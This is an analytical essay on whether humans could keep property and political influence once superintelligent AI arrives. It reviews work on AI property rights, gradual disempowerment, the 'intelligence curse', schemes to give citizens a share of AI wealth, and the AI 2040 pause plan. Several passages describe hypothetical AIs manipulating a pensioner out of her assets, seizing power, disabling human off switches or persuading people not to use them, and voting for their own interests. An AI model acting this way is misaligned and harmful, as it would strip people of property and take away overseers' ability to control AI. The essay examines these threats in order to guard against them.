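A superintelligence could obey property law perfectly and still end up with what people own. For example, an AI lender could offer the pensioner from earlier a generous loan against her flat, with a repayment clause that no human can understand. An AI companion she has talked to every day for ten years could persuade her to leave her shares to a foundation it favours. If she gets a thousand bad offers a year and has a 99.9 per cent chance of turning down each one, she has a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one that year.

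Fraud is easier to remedy in principle, because a court can reverse it, but someone first has to discover and prove it. If ownership records are digital and AIs can forge any document or video, the pensioner may be unable to prove that she ever owned the flat.

Native Americans lost a great deal of land through legal procedures. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots and initially barred the owners from selling them for 25 years. The government declared much of the remaining land surplus and opened it to settlers. Many plot owners later lost their land through sales or unpaid taxes, sometimes after officials had lifted the protection early. By 1934, tribes and their members held about 48 million acres, down from 138 million. Being under the same law as the settlers did little to protect Native Americans' land, because they had not written that law and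 often could not get good advice about it.

People could also lose their property through the contracts that Salib and Goldstein hope will keep the peace between humans and AIs. In their model, both sides gain from every completed sale, which assumes that people can tell a good bargain from a bad one. An honest AI adviser as capable as the AI on the other side would help a great deal, but a person's property would then depend on the adviser's alignment. Ownership was supposed to make people less dependent on AIs' goals.

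Taxes could have the same effect. If server racks in the pensioner's flat would earn far more than she does, a tax on the full rental value of land could force her to sell. The tax would apply equally to everyone, so a working AI might not see it as a threat. An AI that expected to retire might, and would have reason to vote against the tax if it could. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Productive AIs can take some reassurance from this, but it doesn't help people who produce nothing.

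### The conditions, and the case for law over values

If people can no longer offer anything that AIs want, AIs would have good reason to respect human property if:

- no single AI, and no group acting as one, can seize power and run the economy alone
- AIs come under the same property law as people while people are still useful
- many powerful AIs expect to live on their savings one day, or depend on others that do
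- those AIs would see the robbery of humans as a threat to themselves
- few powerful AIs hate people, or want something people own at almost any cost
- courts can enforce the law against the strongest AIs, and people can avoid signing or voting their property away.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails without the first condition. He puts the chance of an AI explosively improving its own software at 5 to 10 per cent. In an interview with AXRP, he put the risk of something like extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and they leave out smaller losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose what they own.

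Hanson made an earlier, simpler argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she cares mainly that the locals are law-abiding enough to respect her savings. She doesn't need them to share her religion or taste in music. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people's retirement income should let them live comfortably in a very rich world.

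Obeying the law requires much less of an AI than sharing all of human morality. Filan raised the possibility that shared values could backfire, because an AI that thinks about humans a lot might be more likely to hate them than one that wants something random. Assadi called this plausible, though he doesn't believe it.

A retiree who moves to a new country has some protection for her property because the people there expect to grow old themselves, and because she can leave if the law changes. With superintelligences, humans might have neither safeguard, since AIs might never need to retire and people might have nowhere else to go. In that case, AIs would respect human property reliably only if they cared about the law for its own sake, even when they would gain by breaking it. Caring about the law is itself a value, though a narrow one, and developers would have to instil it so firmly that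 AIs passed it on to the successors they designed.

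## Whether governments and markets would still answer to people

Governments run the courts and police that protect property. Even if AI systems obeyed every law, governments that had lost interest in what people wanted could legally tax away their savings or rezone their homes. People would also suffer if companies gradually stopped producing what they needed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets could stop answering to people without any AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. Each step of the argument is fairly modest, but the paper concludes that humanity could permanently lose its influence and perhaps die out.

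### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though often badly. People steer them on purpose by voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have influence that they rarely notice, because these systems need people to run.

A café tries to sell coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP is paid to workers. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on his police, so he has to be careful how he treats their families.

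Culture also depends on people, because a belief or custom spreads only if people adopt it. One that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. This didn't prevent murderous ideologies, but it limited how much harm they could do before they ran out of supporters.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". He thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, people owe much of their good treatment to being useful, and can't count on it continuing once they are no longer needed.

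### What changes when AI fills these roles

A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments will probably beat one that waits for human approval. It may also face lower taxes and fewer regulations, since employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Automation can also speed up because people expect it. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays has little reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital that then runs short of radiologists has to buy the AI.

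A state that collects its revenue from AI companies and automates its police and civil service also needs its citizens less. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that population size used to underpin a country's power in competition with other states, but that the number of AI chips it has may come to matter more, because a large collection of AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce.

AI systems can create and recommend cultural ideas as well as distribute them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney has done little harm, but it has spread partly because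 AI models can easily reproduce it, which was not true of any earlier story or fashion.

These systems might fail to correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and support the people they put out of work, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people more dependent on the government just as it became less dependent on them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, but citizens who live on government payments don't have that leverage over it. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, weakening both the rules and public demand for them.

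People could lose influence over markets and governments even if every AI did what it was told. Imagine two farming companies, each with an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. One owner reads every contract before signing, and the other lets her AI sign. The second company gets better deals and takes most of the market, so the first owner has to stop reading contracts or go out of business. Both AIs then report, truthfully, that the land would earn more from data centres than from wheat. The owners agree to the change because they asked for profit. The government's AI, told to raise revenue, recommends approval. Food becomes more expensive for everyone, though no person or AI intended that.

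The two owners are now richer, however, and can still afford bread. Many critics of the argument start from people like them.

### Losing influence and losing necessities

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live very well but can no longer steer society, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
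|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but AI systems make most economic decisions and more and more production serves AI operations | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, or firms stop supplying what people need to live |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but citizens can't follow or change what AI-run agencies do | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they can't understand |
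| Culture | Human art flourishes in a corner of a mostly AI-made culture | AI-made content reliably overrides people's judgement |

They compare the relative form in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the countries they live in. The absolute form could look strange. Cognition would be cheap even if land was expensive, so people might have all the virtual entertainment they wanted but not enough to eat.

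The case for relative disempowerment is much stronger than the case for absolute disempowerment. It requires only that AI systems take over decisions and that people find it hard to take them back. Absolute disempowerment also requires everyone who still owns or governs anything to fail to keep people fed. But even relative disempowerment is not inevitable because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people can delegate decisions and keep ways to change the rules.

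### AI revenue and oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a narrower argument about money. They start with "rentier states", which get much of their income from selling a resource such as oil. Most governments raise more revenue when their citizens become more productive, so they have a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts. A government funded by oil needs only enough of these to export the oil.

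Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect as oil, even on countries that have no oil. Once AI does most of the work, governments will tax the companies that own it, and educating citizens will no longer bring in money. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still prefer human teachers, but they worry that nobody with power would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine say that when ordinary countries' revenue starts to look like that of these three countries, the curse is taking hold.

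Such a shift could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, report a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable wage base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the most that a tax on wages could raise falls from about 46 to 9.5 per cent of GDP, so no tax rate on wages could make up the difference.

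The comparison with oil may understate the problem. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler prepares for that, but AI should keep improving. Oil states also still need people to staff ministries and armies, work that AI might do instead. On the other hand, an oilfield can't move abroad, whereas Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already shift their intangible assets to low-tax countries. A government might therefore have less of the revenue that would let it neglect its people, and AI companies might have more power over it than oil companies have over Norway.

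Drago and Laine also use much older history to argue that technology affects who gets looked after. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield and everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and economic inequality fell. AI chips look more like bronze now, since they are expensive and a few companies and countries have most of them. Cheap AI that anyone could run would be more like iron.

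### What research on oil states has found

In an influential 2001 paper, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for differences such as income. However, oil exporters may differ from other countries in ways his data didn't capture.

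Kevin Tsui tried to avoid this problem in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) by studying the timing and size of oil discoveries, which depend more on geology than on politics. He estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, pushes a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its trend after three decades.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. Countries generally did not, and some results suggested the opposite. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If they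 are right, the danger comes from governments receiving oil money directly.

Other factors can also matter a great deal. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

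Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a state with advanced AI, because the state could use surveillance to detect a rebellion early and autonomous drones to defeat it. Oman also shows that people's welfare can improve without their gaining political influence, since Omanis became much healthier but couldn't vote the sultan out.

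Norway is the best-known exception. It has invested its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its citizens control the government that controls the fund. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway already being a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

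In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reader objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The objection seems right, and the two governments rely on resource revenue to about the same extent, which further weakens the simple version of the theory. Drago and Laine answer with research on how sources of revenue shape a state over time. When Peru's government grew rich from guano (bird droppings sold as fertiliser) in the nineteenth century, it abolished other taxes and put off building an efficient administration. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided half of Chile's government revenue, which allowed the state to grow without confronting the country's inequality.

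On the whole, the research gives decent evidence that resource money helps autocrats stay in power, and much weaker evidence that it brings down established democracies. This is fairly good news for people in the democracies where much of the AI industry is based. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government got about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources and still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight. There has never been a country that needed almost none of its people's work.

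### Owners and their advisers

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues often ask how the people at the top would lose power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter says shareholders already know little about what their companies do, but still get most of the surplus and can spend it as they like. He expects the same if AI runs the companies, with shareholders or dictators holding concentrated power. He asks for one story, however crude, in which each step is plausible and no human ends up in charge.

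Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, takes a similar view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on the paper puts the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at around 40 per cent, but his figure includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether rule by a few people should count as gradual disempowerment.

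Defenders of the paper reply that leaders can lose power through a series of bargains, each of which suits them. A chief executive might agree to let his AI do as it pleases with the company after a century, in return for being rich and powerful until then. If his rivals grow faster by making such bargains, he may have to make one to stay in business.

The most promising objection is that AI could help people notice all this. Someone worried about the future could ask an aligned AI adviser what is likely to happen and, if the outlook is bad, what to do about it. The adviser could also help design agreements that people would never have thought of. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents that knew their users' preferences could take part in lawmaking on their behalf, in matters that people lack the time or ability to follow. Representatives would then learn much more about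 what people want than they can from occasional elections.

One reply, which a commenter jokingly calls a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", is that AI advisers can't supply wisdom their users don't want. People often prefer to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief, and an AI that respects these preferences may serve them faithfully and still lead them to a bad outcome. If developers instead built advisers that pushed people to think harder, the advisers would be deciding which of a person's wishes should take priority.

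But this reply doesn't need to be true of everybody. Another commenter argues that if only 1 per cent of people took good advice, humans might suffer a terrible loss of influence over the future, perhaps 99 per cent of it, but still keep the rest, because those who listened could copy whatever strategies worked for others. They might also help their neighbours catch up.

Competition is a bigger problem for the advisers. In the farming example, an honest adviser could warn both owners that they would lose control by handing over their contracts, and each would still have to do it unless the other agreed not to. Duvenaud makes this point about perfectly aligned personal AIs in general. Advice helps with such a problem only if it leads to an agreement that people can enforce, and enforcement again depends on governments.

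Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might achieve what they want better than they could. This is a reasonable argument for delegating individual decisions, as a pensioner does with a good fund manager. It is less convincing for giving up the power to change the arrangement, because people need that power most when they have misjudged the AI.

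### Votes and opposition

People would also still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation to hold AI agents legally responsible. In response to the objection that this would hasten disempowerment, the paper notes that humans will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting has the advantage that it doesn't depend on being economically useful, since a retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's.

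Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Officials might be unable to check the answers without more AI. A defender of their paper compares this with Britain, where the tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it.

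A critic replies that British kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew the same could happen to them. The critic is right about the history, which suggests that rulers fight to keep power while they still can. Voters might do so too, but only if they saw that they were losing it.

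*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences on contested political issues, and it warns that people who let AI form their opinions may get worse at reasoning for themselves. If the companies whose AI persuades voters also want them to vote a certain way, elections could show strong public support for arrangements that leave the public with very little.

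Jedlička (2026) makes the best published criticism of this scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technology and organise against it. What people believe about AI can also matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and major conflict, perhaps well before AI can do everything.

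This is a serious gap in the original argument, though opposition could also fail. A general strike could stop a government within days while the country still depends on its workers, but it would be only a protest once machines did the work. Jedlička's argument is therefore much more reassuring if people object early.

### The people rich countries already support

Nearly every developed country spends a great deal on people whose work it doesn't need, including retired, disabled and destitute people. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, use this to argue that the pessimists may be too fatalistic. They suggest such support could last because a rich citizen who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who keep funding it because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. This mechanism doesn't depend on whether the recipients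 can work.

This is good evidence against the idea that governments support only productive people, but weaker evidence about a world in which hardly anyone is productive. Pensioners today can rely on younger relatives who work and vote, and most workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old. If everybody lived on transfers, no large group of workers would be left to defend the transfers.

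People would also have more to lose from a single bad decision. Someone who loses her savings today can usually look for a job, but a pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to. In a fully automated economy, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Trammell and Ho accept that the arrangement could be fragile. By the same logic, they point out, robot owners could support everyone else forever through charity alone, if each owner cooperated only with others who gave. Nobody proposes to rely on this, because a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end it. The welfare state is much sturdier because it is also backed by laws and elections, but it has never had to function without workers.

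### Signs that would separate the two views

Both sides expect AI to do more work and make more decisions, so measuring automation will not settle much. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much they spend without supervision, and how complicated legislation becomes. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for an index of how much agency people are losing. These would show how far people have delegated. Whether institutions still answer to them is better judged by what happens afterwards:

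| Sign | If institutions served people because they needed them | If votes and norms are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tax revenue from labour | Falls | Also falls |
| Public spending on people, as a share of national income | Falls soon after | Holds steady or rises |
| Policy after a change of government | Changes less and less | Changes about as much as before |
| AI systems that agencies withdraw when the public objects | Become rare, because withdrawal costs too much | Remain common |
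| Prices of food, housing and energy relative to ordinary people's incomes | Rise | Stay stable or fall |

The share of tax revenue from labour is useful mainly for identifying when governments no longer depend on taxing wages, which is when we can start to test whether they still answer to people. While those taxes fund most of what governments do, generous welfare is little evidence of how governments would behave without them. Norway's experience with oil revenue shows that a government can draw on another source of income and still answer to its voters.

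Some of the other signs are ambiguous. Spending on schools could fall because AI tutors are cheap or because people have fewer children, and energy prices could rise for a few years while power supply catches up with demand from data centres. Stronger signs would be children learning less, or prices continuing to rise while governments that had promised to act did nothing.

Comparisons between countries would help more than any single trend. If AI profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue in some democracies ten years before others, researchers could check whether the early ones cut support for their citizens or became less responsive to them, much as they have done with oil discoveries. The later countries could learn from the result while their governments still needed workers, but only if AI spread slowly enough to give them that time.

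## Arrangements meant to secure a human share

If governments might neglect people whose work they no longer need, people have good reason to secure a claim on AI wealth while they can still bargain. Two schemes that provide the same income can leave people in very different positions once somebody wants to stop paying, though supporters usually describe such schemes by the income alone.

Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. Private charity gives the least, and capital with a physical off switch gives the most:

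| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | If the government or a company defects | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners of AI and robots, by choice | The donors | Payments stop and nobody can sue | It lasts only as long as donors want it to |
| Basic income | Taxpayers, mainly companies once wages shrink | Lawmakers, whom citizens elect | The government can stop paying; a company can move its profits abroad | Citizens own nothing if payments stop |
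| Sovereign wealth fund | Whoever supplies the first capital, then the companies the fund owns | The government, as a shareholder | Dividends follow a company that moves; a government can raid the whole fund | The same government regulates the companies and profits from them |
| Universal basic capital | Whoever supplies the shares, then the companies | Citizens, with their own votes | Dividends continue unless the government taxes or seizes the shares; a company can hold back its profits | People may sell their shares or not bother to vote |
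| Basic capital with an off switch | The same, plus the cost of the switches | Each owner, over particular machines | Owners can shut their machines down | Accidents, sabotage and blackmail |

The order is only rough. A democratically run fund that votes a large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of citizens with a few shares each, and shares without votes provide little beyond income. But Trammell and Ho are confident that both a wealth fund and personal shares give citizens more control than a basic income does.

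Under a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by electing the lawmakers who tax and regulate them, and a company can escape those lawmakers by moving abroad. A wealth fund that owned shares in the company would still receive dividends after the move and could still vote against the directors. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's helps pay for public services. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that would give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*. AI companies would pay for part of it, as Small reports in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (2026). But a government that owned much of the AI industry might regulate it more gently because it would share in the profits.

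The off switch is the most extreme proposal. Citizens would own particular machines and could redirect them, shut them down or destroy them, much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and use it mainly to show how far control could go. If 100 million people had switches and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrecking something by accident or out of malice, there would be about 100 incidents a year. A country could tolerate that if each switch controlled one rack of servers, but not if one switch could bring down the power grid. A superintelligence might also disable the switches or talk people out of using them, so they would probably work better against a government than against an AI.

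People could use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious why the state should give them shares directly. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons: people might save too little, the state might invest more cheaply than individuals can, and widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones. The last seems the strongest. One vote in a huge company gives its owner almost no control, so hardly anyone would pay extra for it, even though everyone is safer if no small group holds most of the votes.

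### When a government stops paying

Suppose the pensioner from earlier has no income except a basic income of $25,000 a year, which the government funds by taxing AI companies. If a new government drops the payment from its budget, her income falls to zero. She can protest, sue if the constitution guarantees the payment, or vote against the government at the next election, which may be four years away.

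Now suppose she instead owns $500,000 of voting shares that pay a 5 per cent dividend. She gets the same $25,000, but the companies pay it to her directly, so the government has no payment to stop and would have to pass a new law to take her money. A 60 per cent tax on dividends would leave her with $10,000, and confiscating the shares would leave her with nothing, just as ending the basic income would. Shares don't protect her from a determined government, but it would have to take her money openly, whereas it could end a basic income by leaving it out of the budget.

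Citizens may own most of a company's shares and still not control it. If they own 60 per cent and the founders own 40 per cent, citizens can outvote the founders only if the holders of more than two-thirds of the citizens' shares vote the same way. If the holders of only 30 per cent do, they cast 18 per cent of all votes against the founders' 40 per cent. Citizens could let a fund vote for them, but then whoever ran the fund would have most of the control.

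The basic income is safer than the shares if a company defects. Directors can usually decide to keep all the profits instead of paying a dividend. The pensioner would then have to sell shares or help to replace the directors, whereas a basic income funded by a tax on profits would continue. If she received half her income in each form, she would still have $12,500 if either the government or the companies stopped paying, but she could lose everything if the two were working together.

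Shares and a basic income also differ in how easily people can give up their future income. A pensioner who can sell her shares may do so in a bad year and have no income afterwards. Under a basic income, a government can forbid people to borrow against future payments, as the United States already does for social security. It could restrict share sales too, but each restriction makes the shares less like property.

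### Taxing tokens, promising profits and selling shares

All of these schemes need a source of money or shares. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies usually charge for. The AI company would pay a percentage of each bill to the government of the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would get revenue too.

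The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens customers had used, in three stages:

1. It tries to verify the number from its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has long used a similar method to stop oil companies from understating their income.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show auditors how the model produced its answers.

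Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages are still unsolved, so at present auditors would need the third. A company could also avoid the tax by running an open model on its own computers. They suggest detecting this with an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can report what the chips are doing.

One proposal is to tax tokens rather than computation. If engineers halved the computation needed to write a website, a tax on computation would raise half as much for the same work, whereas the number of tokens would stay the same. But a token tax set as a percentage of the bill would also raise less if competition forced companies to pass the saving on to customers. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

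Critics can fairly object that the tax might lead AI companies to innovate less or move elsewhere, and that powerful countries might retaliate. The United States, for example, threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues hope that a coalition such as the EU would be harder to bully than one country, and they would exempt smaller companies from the tax.

The biggest limitation of the proposed tax in a world with superintelligence is that it would apply only to final consumption, not to AI services that one business sells to another. The argument for it is limited to a period when people are still the main consumers. If AI systems later consumed most of what the economy produced, a tax on what people buy would cover a shrinking share of output. The tax would also give nobody control over AI companies, and a government could spend the revenue on whatever it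 liked.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on a promise instead of a tax. An AI company would agree in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a significant fraction of world output. Suppose it owed nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between there and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent of anything above that. A company with profits of 5 per cent of world output would owe

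0.01 × 0.9% + 0.20 × 4% ≈ 0.81% of world output

That is about $900 billion at today's prices, or roughly $110 for each person on Earth. The company's profits would be about $5.5 trillion, roughly what the US federal government collects in a year.

A court could in principle enforce the clause as a contract, but the company might shift its profits to a business that had never signed, or offer to settle for much less. By then it would also be powerful enough to lobby for a change in the law. Signing is voluntary, so the company that eventually dominates might be one that refused. And unless the contract says who can spend the money, recipients have no more say than they would under ordinary philanthropy.

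In Nick Bostrom's open global investment model (2025), one or more private companies would develop advanced AI under safety rules set by the host government. People and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in these companies and would have whatever votes their shares carried. Bostrom hopes that a foreign government with a large stake would have less reason to fear or sabotage the project.

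Share ownership may be easier to arrange than a new international agency, because companies and stock markets already exist. A company's host government could still nationalise it, and foreign shareholders might have little recourse. The main problem is that people need money to invest. If an investment grew a thousandfold, $100 would become $100,000, but people who couldn't spare anything would get nothing. Governments could buy shares for their poorer citizens, but that would amount to universal basic capital. Many governments are also poor, which is part of the case for a worldwide dividend, such as the one Yelizarova proposes in *The Missing Institution*.

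### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

A tax or a share scheme is of little use if countries race to superintelligence before they can agree on one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the July 2026 proposal mentioned earlier, has the subtitle *Plan A* and combines a dividend with a way to slow down. Its six authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. But they do predict what would happen if governments followed it:

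| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race |
| Early 2030s | They raise a shared limit on AI capability together |
| 2033 | Americans begin to receive a citizen's dividend |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at about the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | AIs get the final say over the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

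Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, explains how the agreement is supposed to work even if both sides want to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the few companies and factories that can make advanced AI chips, trace the chips that already exist, and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. All AI research would be public, which would let dozens of companies around the world catch up. The countries would also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power. This works like Trammell and Ho's off switch, except that governments would control it.

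Spreading computing power across countries is meant to stop any one from dominating. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing 150 per cent a year while China's grows 100 per cent. After ten years America's would have grown about nine times as much as China's, so Plan A limits growth to monitored economic zones. Other countries get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth but little say in decisions, so most of humanity could become very rich without gaining much control over the plan.

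### What the dividend would be worth

Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $1 million per person by 2035. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend is tied to computing power, and these amounts are adjusted for a huge fall in the prices of most other goods. They are a poor guide to how much people could afford of anything that stayed scarce, such as land.

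The dividend grows 64-fold in two years. But Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that countries in the scenario limit economic growth to one doubling a year, or fourfold over two years. If both figures measure the same thing, the dividend's share of national income has to rise sixteenfold, so it can't start above about 6 per cent. More likely, the dollar amounts are an unusual measure of purchasing power. Either way, the $1.6 million figure is an unreliable guide to what a household could spend.

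The 85 per cent figure that Rodriguez and Cox give is the economy's annual growth rate around 2032–33, not the share of labour that AI has automated. In their scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have a job by 2036–37. The scenario has 60 million AI agents in 2033, running continuously at 20 times human speed. They do about as many hours of work as five billion people with 40-hour weeks, which helps explain the jobs forecast.

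Many economists would dispute the growth rates. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very quickly, but they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 or 5 per cent more reasonable. At 5 per cent a year, the American economy would produce about $140,000 per person in 2035, so it could not pay everyone a million dollars at today's prices. Even in the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches only 15 per cent a year by 2030, though the model stops in that year.

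Even the first payment would be hard to fund without extraordinary growth. Paying every American $25,000 would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than the federal government now spends in total.

The dividend is also a basic income, whatever its size, so a later government could stop paying it, and more than nine in ten Americans would have no wages to fall back on. Paying part of the dividend in voting shares would make it safer without changing the amount.

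### What has to go right

The scenario stipulates that the American government makes wise choices. Its authors try to have everyone else behave realistically, and they think China would agree to the deal because it is behind in the race and would benefit from a tie. They also assume that developers can safely confine AIs as capable as the best human experts, then use them to work out how to align more capable ones.

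According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors give it or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if such a plan is adopted. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

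Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections would not settle who keeps the technological lead or how countries divide the gains. Letting Chinese companies catch up would make the deal attractive to Beijing but could make it unacceptable in Washington. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing might regard it as containment. This is probably the strongest objection to the plan, because the features China would want are the ones American politicians would find hardest to defend. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale.

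A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a government that thought AI companies were so dangerous would leave them in private hands. Nationalising them might make it easier for Washington to enforce a deal with China, but it would also give a president direct control over the country's most powerful AIs. The dividend would then depend even more on the government's goodwill.

Cheating is the main technical worry. *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the other 1.5 per cent. If inspectors missed 6 per cent, a secret project would have four times as many chips and could presumably move faster. Publishing research makes the open projects easier to trust, but a secret project could use everything they published. A commenter on the paper adds that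 newly published methods might make already downloaded AI models dangerously capable. The paper accepts that the arrangement can't last forever, partly because better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AIs on modest hardware.

The pause ends around 2040 if researchers are by then very confident that the AIs are aligned. Governments would keep deciding ordinary policy, while AIs would have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and could block a coup, which could protect elections from a would-be dictator. The handover would probably have to be hard to reverse, because otherwise a president planning a coup could dismiss the AIs first. People would still influence most decisions, but perhaps not whether AIs should have this role.

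### Who would get the galaxies

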